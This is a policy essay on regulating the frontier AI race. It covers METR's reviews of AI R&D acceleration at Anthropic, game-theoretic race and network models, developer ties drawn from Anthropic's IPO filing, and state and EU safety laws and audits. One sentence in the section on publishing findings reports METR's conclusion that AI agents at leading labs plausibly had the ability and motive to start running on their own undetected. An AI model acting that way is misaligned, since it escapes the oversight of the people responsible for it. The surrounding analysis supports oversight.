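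*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. A capability that was ten years away at the old pace would be about nine years away at 1.1 times that pace, seven at 1.4 and three and a half at 2.9. Further acceleration would shorten all of these times.

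Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration since then. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times.

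Staff impressions are even weaker evidence. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with it as without it. METR pointed out that they had answered with little effort, and that one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company to the same degree. METR (2026) had made a similar complaint in May, when it found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because of the size and framing of a staff survey.

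Anthropic also has an interest in the answer. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that the company has set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one, and plans to have stronger protection against theft and closer internal monitoring in place by then. A finding that it has not reached the threshold gives it more time. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during the assessment, and fast progress may appeal to investors. A regulator therefore cannot correct the company's figures simply by raising or lowering them.

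In August, Anthropic said that it did not believe its models had reached the early-warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. This outside review added a second judgement based on much of the same evidence that Anthropic had seen.

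That review was not fully independent either. Anthropic invited METR in, decided what it could see and had the right to remove non-public information from what METR published. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, but companies give it access to models and free use of them. A regulator with legal powers to demand records would depend less on the companies' goodwill.

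### What rivals learn about each other

Measuring progress may change the race, because developers who learn how far their rivals have come may become more or less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models this effect.

Each team in the model has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, winning depends more on capability than on lowering safety.

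If capabilities are public, the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. Its safety level is that lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so two nearly equal teams take hardly any precautions. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks. With two teams, a team of capability x chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), also up to 1. The stronger team wins, so the danger is greatest when both are weak. If teams do not know even their own capability, they have less reason to take risks, because they cannot tell whether they need to.

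For two teams, the formulas give these disaster risks:

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Unknown | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

The danger is always lowest when developers don't know even their own capability, but a regulator can hardly keep them from knowing it. The realistic comparison is between each developer knowing only its own capability and all of them knowing everyone's. Public knowledge increases the danger when capability matters a lot, because two strong developers may still be close together. It reduces the danger when enmity is moderate and capability matters little, as in the third row.

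The better team always wins in this model, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption for a race between two states. State i has a net performance k_i, again its capability minus its safety level, and wins with probability

e^(m·k_i) / (e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j)).

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, and m is the decisiveness of the race. With a performance lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time at m = 1, 77% at m = 6 and 98% at m = 20. At low decisiveness, cutting corners on safety improves a state's chance of winning only a little, so both states are careful. Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because it becomes worthwhile to sacrifice a lot of safety for a small advantage.

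Making capabilities public now reduces the danger in some races and increases it in others. States compete less when they discover a wide gap between them, but abandon precautions when they discover a narrow one. In an example with an enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44, private information is more dangerous when m is below 6, and public information is more dangerous when m is above 6. As decisiveness falls, close rivals that know each other's capabilities soon become more careful. States that know only their own capability adjust much more slowly, and a weak one may keep taking risks to catch up with a rival whose capability it doesn't know.

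Publicity need not add much risk. For the same enmity and range of capability, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, which correspond to unlimited decisiveness, give a disaster risk of about 49% with or without it. The danger is greater under every information condition if the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Each side then gains less from its own precautions, because the other side's tests still put it at risk. This assumption seems closer to AI development, where runners-up also train and release powerful systems.

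Emery-Xu and colleagues support the model with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union only 4. Credible information might have prevented the rush. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, showed the United States that a close rival was ahead and led President Eisenhower to speed up a satellite programme he had not treated as urgent.

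These cases illustrate the mechanisms but hardly test them. The Air Force was mistaken about its rival, whereas the states in the model know the true range of capabilities. The main danger of the missile race was also the build-up of weapons rather than an accident during development. The atomic bomb better supports the role of decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast the remaining time accurately, and it then pressed ahead despite a physicist's fear that a test might ignite the atmosphere.

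A regulator would therefore have to judge how decisive the AI race is, which is about as hard as judging its length. The race would be highly decisive if AI sped up its developer's own research, because a small lead could then grow, and less decisive if progress still depended on ideas that nobody can schedule. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded claims of rapid and certain progress can add to the danger by making it seem worthwhile to cut corners. They gave the excitement over language models as an example, citing a 2022 survey in which experts saw a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at every job by 2060. The progress measured since then makes that example less convincing.

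### Publishing or reporting in confidence

Anthropic's redactions illustrate the choice between public and confidential disclosure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could speed up other developers. Both models leave out this possibility, because information in them changes how careful a developer is but not how capable it is.

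When measurements are confidential, outsiders cannot check the result. Infobae reports that METR admitted the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. By contrast, Fithian and ErnestScribbler could find weaknesses in the time horizon because METR had published enough of its data. A regulator that kept all measurements secret would lose this free scrutiny and might base a rule on an error that nobody else could notice.

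Both models depend on the gap between rivals, so a regulator could publish the pace of the industry as a whole while developers report the results of unreleased AI systems to it in confidence. There is a precedent for publishing joint findings. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR published its conclusion that AI agents at such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without anyone knowing.

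Even an industry-wide figure can affect the race. thezvi writes that METR's findings on Anthropic moved many people towards expecting faster progress, and developers act on such beliefs. But withholding such a figure from the public would also withhold it from legislators and the people who would bear the harm. Under the models, there is no reason to withhold it unless developers would remain ignorant without its publication, and leading developers already have their own internal results.

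There is a stronger case for keeping the ranking of developers secret, at least while the leaders are close together and a small advantage seems likely to decide the outcome. If one developer is far ahead, or progress is still largely a matter of luck, publishing the gap may discourage the others from taking risks to catch up. This works only if they believe the figure, and a leader has a reason to exaggerate, so it should come from a regulator or an outside evaluator that has tested the models.

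Confidentiality would be only partial. Anyone can test a model after its release, and a regulator that suddenly imposed stricter terms on one company would reveal something about what it had found. The regulator would also need people able to interpret what it received. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to put it together.

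## Working out who is connected to whom

The thresholds so far assume a well-mixed population, in which every developer competes with all the others and can copy any of them. Real companies have fewer ties, and some have far more than others. Cimpeanu and colleagues investigated whether this changes the need for regulation. They kept the payoffs of the original race, left out the conditionally safe developers and placed the rest on a network. Linked developers race against each other and can copy each other.

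### The race on a network

The simulations covered four kinds of network:

- In a complete graph, each of 100 developers has a link to all the others. This is the well-mixed population again.
- In a square lattice, 1,024 developers occupy a grid of 32 by 32, each with links to its four nearest neighbours. Opposite edges join up, so nobody sits at a border.
- A Barabási-Albert network grows to 1,000 developers one at a time. Each newcomer forms links with two existing developers and tends to choose those that already have many.
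- A Dorogovtsev-Mendes-Samukhin network also grows to 1,000. Each newcomer picks an existing link at random and connects to the developers at both ends, which creates a triangle. A developer's rivals are therefore often rivals of each other, a property known as clustering.

The last two are scale-free networks, in which most developers have few links and a few have very many. The share of developers with k links falls roughly as 1/k³. Developers have four links on average, as in the lattice, but by a standard approximation the best-connected of 1,000 developers has about 60.

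Each developer starts as safe or unsafe at random and behaves the same way in all its races. Its score is its total earnings from those races. The program repeatedly picks a developer and one of its neighbours and applies the copying formula, with the strength of imitation β set at 1 instead of the earlier 0.1. With this setting, a developer in an early race, where scores differ by tens or hundreds, almost always copies a neighbour that earns more and almost never one that earns less. On the scale-free networks, each developer had on average 10,000 opportunities to copy. Cimpeanu and colleagues averaged the results of 25 runs on each of ten networks of each type.

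On the lattice, developers behaved almost exactly as they did in the well-mixed population, except that some safe development survived near the upper end of the early dilemma zone, where the well-mixed population had none. The results hardly changed when each developer had eight neighbours instead of four. Having fewer rivals therefore makes little difference as long as every developer has the same number.

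The scale-free networks had a much larger effect. In early races, they made unsafe development less common under most conditions, and clustering strengthened this effect. The dilemma zone shrank but did not disappear. With a speed advantage of 1.5, the networks helped most at disaster risks towards the top of the zone, such as 0.65 and 0.78, and did not help at low risks within it. Cimpeanu and colleagues still recommend regulation when a race is early or when nobody knows which kind of race it is.

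In late races, well-mixed developers sometimes took fewer risks than would have benefited them. More developers took risks on scale-free networks, so a regulator would have less reason to encourage risk-taking there. But the extra risk-taking sometimes continued at risk levels where safety was better for the group. Cimpeanu and colleagues call this rare, but their payoffs leave out harm to the public, so it could be a more serious drawback than it appears in the model.

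### How hubs spread a behaviour

The difference comes from hubs, the developers with far more links than most. Cimpeanu and colleagues count a developer as a hub if it has at least a third as many links as the best-connected one. In the early dilemma zone, hubs acted safely more often than other developers.

The payoff table for a disaster risk of 0.6 helps to explain why. On a lattice, a single unsafe developer surrounded by safe ones earns 60.5 from each of its four races, for a total of 242. Each of its neighbours races against three safe developers and one unsafe one, and earns about 155 in total. The neighbours copy the unsafe developer because it earns more, so unsafe development spreads.

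Now suppose that the unsafe developer has three links, one of them to a safe hub with 50 links. Even if all three of its rivals are safe, the unsafe developer earns only about 181. The hub earns about 2,500, because its other 49 rivals are safe and it earns 51 from its race with each of them. The hub therefore has no reason to copy the unsafe developer, which copies the hub as soon as it compares their scores.

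Neighbours also copy an unsafe hub, but this reduces its earnings. The table gives the total earnings of such a hub with 50 links, first when half of its neighbours are safe and then after all of them have copied it.

| | Half of the neighbours safe | All neighbours have copied the hub |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe hub** | 1,320 | 2,550 |
| **Unsafe hub** | 2,277 | 1,530 |

The unsafe hub earns more at first by taking prizes from its safe neighbours. Once they become unsafe too, it has to share those prizes and bears the same disaster risk as before. The safe hub becomes richer as its neighbours follow it. A developer with links to both hubs will eventually earn more by following the safe one, and if the hubs are rivals, the unsafe hub will copy the safe one as well.

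When hubs lead in this way, the outcome depends on whether an all-safe or an all-unsafe neighbourhood earns more. The same comparison sets the group threshold of 1 − 1/s, so a scale-free network moves developers towards whatever is best for them as a group. The same reasoning applies to a late race with a low disaster risk, where the all-unsafe neighbourhood earns more.

A hub's number of links can also matter more than whether it is safe. At a risk of 0.6, an unsafe hub whose neighbours have all copied it needs 67% more links than a safe hub to earn as much, but at 0.4 it needs only 11% more. The larger hub is therefore likely to prevail close to the group threshold, whether or not it is safe. This may be why the networks had so little effect at the lower end of the early dilemma zone. It may also help explain the excess of unsafe work in late races, where Cimpeanu and colleagues found that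 hubs tended towards unsafe development even when safety was better for the group.

Clustering probably helps because a hub's followers also race against one another. Safe followers earn 51 from each of these races and unsafe ones 30.6, so safe developers in a clustered group have less incentive to switch to unsafe development.

The results also depend on the simulations starting with a random mix of safe and unsafe developers, which gives many hubs some safe neighbours. If everyone else were unsafe, a safe hub with 50 links would earn 1.8 from each race, or 90 in total. An unsafe neighbour with three links would earn about 122, so the hub would copy it. A scale-free network can spread safe behaviour that already exists in enough places, but an industry that has become entirely unsafe would need something else, such as a rule or a commitment from its best-connected members.

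### Total earnings or earnings per race

All of this depends on adding up each developer's earnings from every race. When Cimpeanu and colleagues instead divided each developer's score by its number of links in the scale-free simulations, most of the benefit disappeared. The results resembled those for lattices and well-mixed populations, apart from slight improvements in the early dilemma zone. In part of the late-race range, where safety would have been better, unsafe development was more common than in the well-mixed population.

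Whether developers compare total or average earnings can reverse who copies whom. Suppose the safe hub has 50 links and half of its neighbours are safe, while one unsafe neighbour races against the hub, one other safe developer and one unsafe developer. The hub earns 1,320 in total and the neighbour 152, so the neighbour copies the hub if developers compare totals. If they compare averages per race, the hub copies the neighbour, because the hub earns 26.4 and the neighbour 50.5.

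Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that the division could represent the cost of maintaining links. If a company trains one model and sells it in 50 markets, its payoff may be close to the sum of its earnings in those markets. If it needs a separate product, sales force and set of approvals for each market, its payoff is closer to the average. Who gets imitated also depends on what the imitators look at. A start-up impressed by a giant's total profit or valuation would follow the giant, whereas investors comparing returns per dollar might prefer the small, fast company.

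Adding up earnings also multiplies the prizes. A developer with 50 links takes part in 50 separate races, each with its own prize of 10,000. This is plausible for a company that competes with different rivals in coding tools, medical software and search. If everyone is trying to reach the same decisive capability first, another rival adds no prize and only widens the early dilemma zone.

Reality could lie between the two ways of counting. If earnings rose with the square root of the number of links, the hub in the example would score about 187 and its neighbour about 87, so the neighbour would still copy it. But a developer with only eight links, half of them to safe rivals, would score about 75 and would copy the neighbour. An enormous hub can stay influential even if links cost something to maintain, but an industry with a handful of developers has no room for one that large. These are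 single comparisons, and only new simulations could show where a whole population would settle.

### Ties in the real industry

In the model, a single link represents both competition and imitation. Real companies have at least six kinds of tie, and two companies may have one kind without the others.

| Tie | What it can affect | Where to find evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | What a developer loses by being slower | Customers, bids and prices |
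| Imitation | Which precautions spread | Dates of policies and releases |
| Investment | Who gains from a developer's success | Prospectuses and merger files |
| Chips and cloud computing | Who could slow a developer down | Purchase and lease contracts |
| Shared staff | Which methods and habits travel | Hiring records |
| Models built on other models | Which abilities and flaws travel | Licences and usage records |

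Official maps have mostly covered investment and supply. In 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) described an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *will big tech dominate ai part 3*, the CMA separately mapped the six companies' ties to developers of foundation models, the large general models on which others build, and their ties to companies that put such models to use. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission published a staff report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

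These maps are now out of date, at least for Anthropic, which filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026. A company files this document with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that the three companies invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power, sell its Claude models and compete with it. They accounted for 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic warned in the filing that they could favour their own models and that they can see its prices and commercial terms.

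#### Investment

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* puts Amazon's stake in Anthropic after the November listing at 14.7% and Google's at 13.7%. A developer with a stake in its rival has less to lose from coming second, but by the early-race formulas, stakes of this size would ease the race only slightly. Suppose that one of two developers owns 13.7% of the other and counts that share of its rival's earnings as its own. If the rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, safety becomes the investor's better choice above a disaster risk of about 0.74, instead of 0.78. The other company's threshold stays at 0.78 because it gives up the same share of its earnings whatever it does.

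Amazon's shares in Anthropic do not give it control of the company. The shares carry no votes, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amazon has neither a board seat nor an observer at Anthropic. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes, and a trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A regulator that won a safety promise from Amazon therefore could not assume that the promise bound Anthropic.

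The terms of an investment may influence conduct more than its size does. Hindustan Times reports that Google has committed another $20 billion tied to performance targets. NDTV Profit reports that Amazon will release up to $15 billion in instalments as Anthropic reaches milestones in computing capacity. Such conditions could reward speed. A map that showed only who is connected to whom would leave out these conditions, as well as any that rewarded caution.

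#### Chips and cloud computing

Anthropic has committed to spending at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. It has also agreed to equipment leases worth $161.2 billion with the chip company Broadcom. Hindustan Times also reports that Anthropic says switching providers would be slow and expensive. Suppliers therefore look like a natural point of leverage for a regulator.

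But suppliers can also depend on developers. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the yearly value of Anthropic's commitments with its suppliers' revenue. Its spending with Google equals about 4% of the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, compared with 39% for the cloud company Akamai and 63% for SpaceX. Alphabet could press a customer of that size about its precautions without risking much of its revenue, whereas Akamai would be risking a large part of its business.

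SpaceX is also a competitor, since its subsidiary SpaceXAI develops the Grok models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic will pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing power under terms running into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. In the model, a developer gains only by working or winning, but SpaceX also earns money when its rival needs more computing power. SpaceX may therefore lose less from falling behind, but it also gains from the rival moving faster, so the deal could lead to more precautions or fewer.

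#### Staff and borrowed models

People who move between laboratories bring their working methods with them, perhaps including their testing habits. A company can also hire a rival's team without buying the rival. Cleary Gottlieb's *CMA Publishes Update on Its Initial Review Into AI Foundation Models* lists Microsoft's hiring of former Inflection AI employees as one of four arrangements that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was considering for a merger review in 2024. The other three were Microsoft's partnerships with OpenAI and Mistral AI, and Amazon's with Anthropic.

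Some developers may also learn from a rival without its consent, by training their own models on its model's answers. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* says these customers probably included other AI laboratories training on Claude's responses. This is an inference, and the percentage covers every kind of violation. If the inference is correct, a laggard could catch up without doing the same research, and perhaps without the same safety work.

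#### Competition and imitation

The two ties that matter most in the model are the least documented. Among the few developers of the most capable general models, nearly everyone competes with everyone else. This is close to a complete graph, in which every developer has the same number of links and none has the advantage of being a hub. Competition is more uneven among the many companies that adapt these models for particular markets.

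Evidence of imitation is mostly indirect. The safety frameworks that Bengio and colleagues counted could equally mean that developers copy one another or that they responded to the same governments and customers. Large investors and suppliers are hubs on the official maps, but a laboratory that rents computers from Google does not necessarily copy Google's safety tests.

The real industry therefore has hubs, but it does not closely resemble the networks in which hubs helped. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest making the network more uneven to ease the race. The CMA feared that a few firms could use the same kind of concentration to protect their market power, leading to less choice and higher prices. The benefit in the model depends on adding up prizes and on developers copying their richest rivals, so it is a weak reason to tolerate more concentration.

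### Mapping the ties

How much effort a regulator should put into mapping the ties between developers depends on the policy. In an early race, the group threshold of 1 − 1/s is the same on every network because it compares an entirely safe industry with an entirely unsafe one. If the disaster risk is 0.65 and the speed advantage is 1.5, requiring everyone to be safe does not harm the developers as a group, whether or not hubs would have made them safe without the requirement. A wrong map is a bigger problem for a regulator that plans to set no rule or to work through a few influential companies.

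A regulator could build a map in five steps:

1. List the developers first, including foreign ones, and say which capability or market puts a company on the list.
2. Draw a separate map for each kind of tie. Record who depends on whom, the size of the tie for both sides, its main conditions and the date.
3. Read both parties' filings with their exhibits, and use legal powers to request contracts that neither party has published.
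4. Look for imitation in the order of events. If one laboratory repeatedly adopts a precaution soon after another, check whether a law, a customer or a public incident could explain both decisions.
5. Run the model on several plausible maps, adding up earnings in some runs and averaging them in others. Investigate further only those ties that would change the choice of policy.

The third step is harder than it may seem. Cape Fear Advisors, a little-known newsletter that works from SEC filings, compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' filings for 2026. It identified 18 ties, counting an investment and a supply contract with the same company as two. Both companies named each other in only four cases. Only Anthropic named its partner in eight, only the partner named Anthropic in four, and neither named the other in two. Akamai disclosed its contract, worth about $11.6 billion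 over seven years, but Anthropic's prospectus does not mention Akamai. Alphabet refers to Anthropic as "a private company" in its filings, and SpaceX calls it "Customer B" in its quarterly report.

These counts allow a rough estimate of how many ties are still missing. The partners named eight ties, and Anthropic named half of those. If it names half of all its ties, the 12 in its prospectus imply a total of about 24, six more than the newsletter found. This assumes that the two sides' disclosures are independent. They probably are not, because both sides are more likely to disclose a large contract, which would make the true total higher. With so few ties, the estimate could be much too high or too low, but it is still a reason for a regulator not to treat the visible part of the network as the whole.

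Important terms may also appear outside the main text of a filing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found these notes among the 33 exhibits, along with a provision that lets Google tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. News reports are a poor substitute for the documents. Asianet Newsable includes the memory-chip maker Micron among the companies that bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside the listing, but The Tech Portal omits it.

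Even accurate ownership figures can be misread. The October filing limited Amazon's stake to 12%, but Amazon could waive the limit, and reports soon put its holding at 14.7%. Percentages may also differ because some count shares that have not been issued, such as those a lender could receive instead of repayment. A map should therefore state the basis of each figure.

Companies that sell no shares in the United States are harder to map. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that OpenAI, one of Anthropic's closest rivals, has postponed its own listing until 2027, so outsiders have no comparable prospectus for it. Foreign developers may never file one, and a national regulator may be unable to demand their contracts. A laboratory that trains on the answers of a rival's model through an intermediary has no contract to disclose. If the map leaves these developers out,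 domestic companies will look more central than they are, and a policy aimed at the companies that seem most central may miss a competitor whose conduct worries all of them.

Even a complete map of the leading developers would include too few companies to show whether the network is scale-free. In the simulated networks of 1,000, the largest hub has about 15 times the average number of links. In a group of ten, no company can have more than nine rivals, a single new contract may change which one ranks first, and many different patterns would fit the ten link counts equally well. With so few companies, a regulator learns more by asking what would happen if one company changed its behaviour: which others compete with it directly, which have followed it before, and which would have to stop work if it withdrew their chips or computing power.

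## Requiring safety of every developer

A regulator that mandates safety has to decide which developers the rule covers, what they must do, how to detect breaches and how to respond to them. Each decision rests on a guess about the race, and a wrong guess can leave a strict-looking rule with little effect.

### The laws in December 2026

Four laws deal directly with developers of the most capable general models. Their main dividing line is training computation, counted in arithmetic operations.

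| Law | Whom it covers | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
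| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of such models | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Separate maximum for repeat violations |

The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then also test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and secure the model against intruders.

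In California, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statute, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Developers with too little revenue to count as large don't need a framework, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), they must still publish a report on each model's release date, intended uses and restrictions.

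The developer largely decides what its framework contains. An analysis by the California Legislature lists failure to comply with that framework as one of the grounds for a penalty, so a developer can reduce its risk of being penalized by promising less.

Illinois copied much of this and added a yearly audit by an independent third party. It is the first state to require one, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that disclosures to the state and protection for whistleblowers start in 2027, and frameworks and audits a year later. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic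 risks from using their own models internally. This duty matters in an early race because a developer close to winning might keep its best model to itself.

The state laws may not last in their current form. In December 2025 the president ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that some of these laws conflict with federal rules. Neither the order nor the statement is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. The FRONTIER Act, the bill that would matter most, would bar states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting.

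That bill is changing too, according to a report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill's Democratic co-author was reportedly rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and to add audits where AI systems help build their successors. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, so the stricter version is more likely to pass than it was in the summer, but the president could still veto it.

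### Who counts as a racer

A threshold determines which developers the law treats as competitors in a dangerous race, and the American drafts agree closely on where to set it. The FRONTIER Act uses 10²⁶ operations. A failed Utah bill used the same figure and reserved its heaviest duties for developers earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). This agreement is weak evidence that the threshold is right, because legislators borrow from one another.

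In the payoff table for the early race, with a disaster risk of 0.6, a mandate that covers only one of the two developers barely raises their average payoff. If it covers both, they earn 51 each per round. If it covers only one and the other stays unsafe, the covered developer earns 1.8 and the exempt one 60.5, an average of 31.1. Without any mandate, both are unsafe and earn 30.6 each.

For outsiders, the effect of a partial mandate depends on which developers can cause a disaster. If any unsafe developer can, a mandate that covers one of the two developers halves the expected number of disasters. If only the winner's system is powerful enough to do great harm, the mandate doesn't help, because the exempt developer wins and still has a 60% risk of disaster.

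An exempt developer may be too slow to win even if it skips precautions, and legislators presumably count on this. If it works at a fraction v of the leader's pace with precautions, and skipping them multiplies its speed by s, it still loses when v is below 1/s. With a speed advantage of 1.5, exempt developers must therefore be slower than two thirds of the leader's pace, and with an advantage of 2, slower than half. If they are equally fast but started later, the leader needs a head start of more than 1 − 1/s of the time it takes to finish the race, or one third for an advantage of 1.5. A threshold that was safe when the leaders were far ahead can fail when competitors narrow the gap, even if nobody has found a cheaper way to train a model.

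A compute threshold fails sooner if training comes to need less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, to take an invented rate, a model that once took 10²⁶ operations, the American threshold, would take 10²⁵, the European one, after about three years and four months. Revision clauses can deal with part of this problem. SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

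A revenue threshold is based on a different guess, that the race is late and the companies with the largest sales have the most influence on the outcome. In an early race, a laboratory funded by investors could win before it had sold anything. A $500 million threshold would exempt it from the heaviest duties however much computation it used.

There are still good reasons to exempt small firms. A $2 million audit, again an invented figure, would take 0.4% of the revenue of a company at the $500 million line and 20% for one that earned $10 million. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, repeats the worry that strict regulation holds back start-ups and leaves the market to a few big companies. California's two levels are a sensible compromise. The short public report costs a small developer little, and the regulator learns from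 it who is approaching the frontier before that developer has large revenues.

### What detection achieves

Illinois will send auditors to companies whose race may be early or late, and the model gives very different results for the two. The table uses the formulas of Han and colleagues with the values from the worked case. In these formulas, an unsafe developer that is detected loses that round's income.

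| Detection probability | Early race: copying favours always safe above a risk of | Late race: copying favours always safe above a risk of | Late race: safety is better for all above a risk of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0 | 0 |

Detecting unsafe developers hardly affects the early race. An unsafe developer facing a safe one gets 150 per round from the prize and at most 2.4 from the market, so it would lose less than 2% of its earnings even if an inspector caught it in every round. With a disaster risk of 0.6, developers would keep neglecting safety.

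In the late race, catching half of all unsafe work is enough to make developers take precautions even when the risk is below 0.33, where they would earn more without them. The same audit regime can therefore be too weak in an early race and too strict in a late one. Again, it is too strict in the late race only if precautions are expensive and outsiders suffer little harm.

Annual audits widen the difference. If a race takes one year at normal speed, an unsafe developer finishes in eight months and has a two in three chance of being audited in that time. If the auditor spots unsafe work half the time, the chance of catching the developer is one in three. In a twenty-year race, the same developer faces about 13 audits and has roughly a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing them all undetected.

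Harsher market sanctions do not correct the weakness. Han and colleagues examined a rule under which a developer that is caught loses its market income in that round and every later one. In the late race, this rule had the same effect as certain detection. In the early race, it did not change the results, because the developer could still win the prize.

An audit has more effect in an early race if it slows the developer down. Suppose a developer has to redo any work that an auditor finds was done without precautions. Its effective speed falls from s to s × (1 − p_fo), which is no faster than a safe developer's once the detection probability p_fo reaches 1 − 1/s. At s = 1.5, catching one third of unsafe work would remove the advantage, and at s = 3 it would take two thirds. This simple extension of the model assumes that a regulator can make a developer repeat work or hold back a model until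 it has done so. The laws in the table rely mainly on financial penalties, and how large a fine would have to be is part of the choice of incentives.

A regulator does not necessarily need to audit less in a late race. Han and colleagues treat detection and the loss of income as one event, so they find that weaker monitoring can raise welfare when the risk is low. A real regulator can separate the two by auditing every year, learning how dangerous the work is and imposing only a light sanction for breaches that create little risk. Since it does not know how long the race will last, it has a good reason to keep auditing and vary the sanction.

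All this assumes that auditors can recognise unsafe work. In Illinois they will examine whether a developer complies with the law and with its own framework, which is easier to check than whether its model is dangerous. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the change as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. If the framework is vague, an auditor can confirm that the developer complies with it and still miss the risk.

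There may also be too few competent auditors. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 53 postponed audits until 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require them. Waiting for good auditors does little harm if the race is long, but if it might end before 2030, a regulator would do better to start with the few it can find and have them examine the leading developers first.

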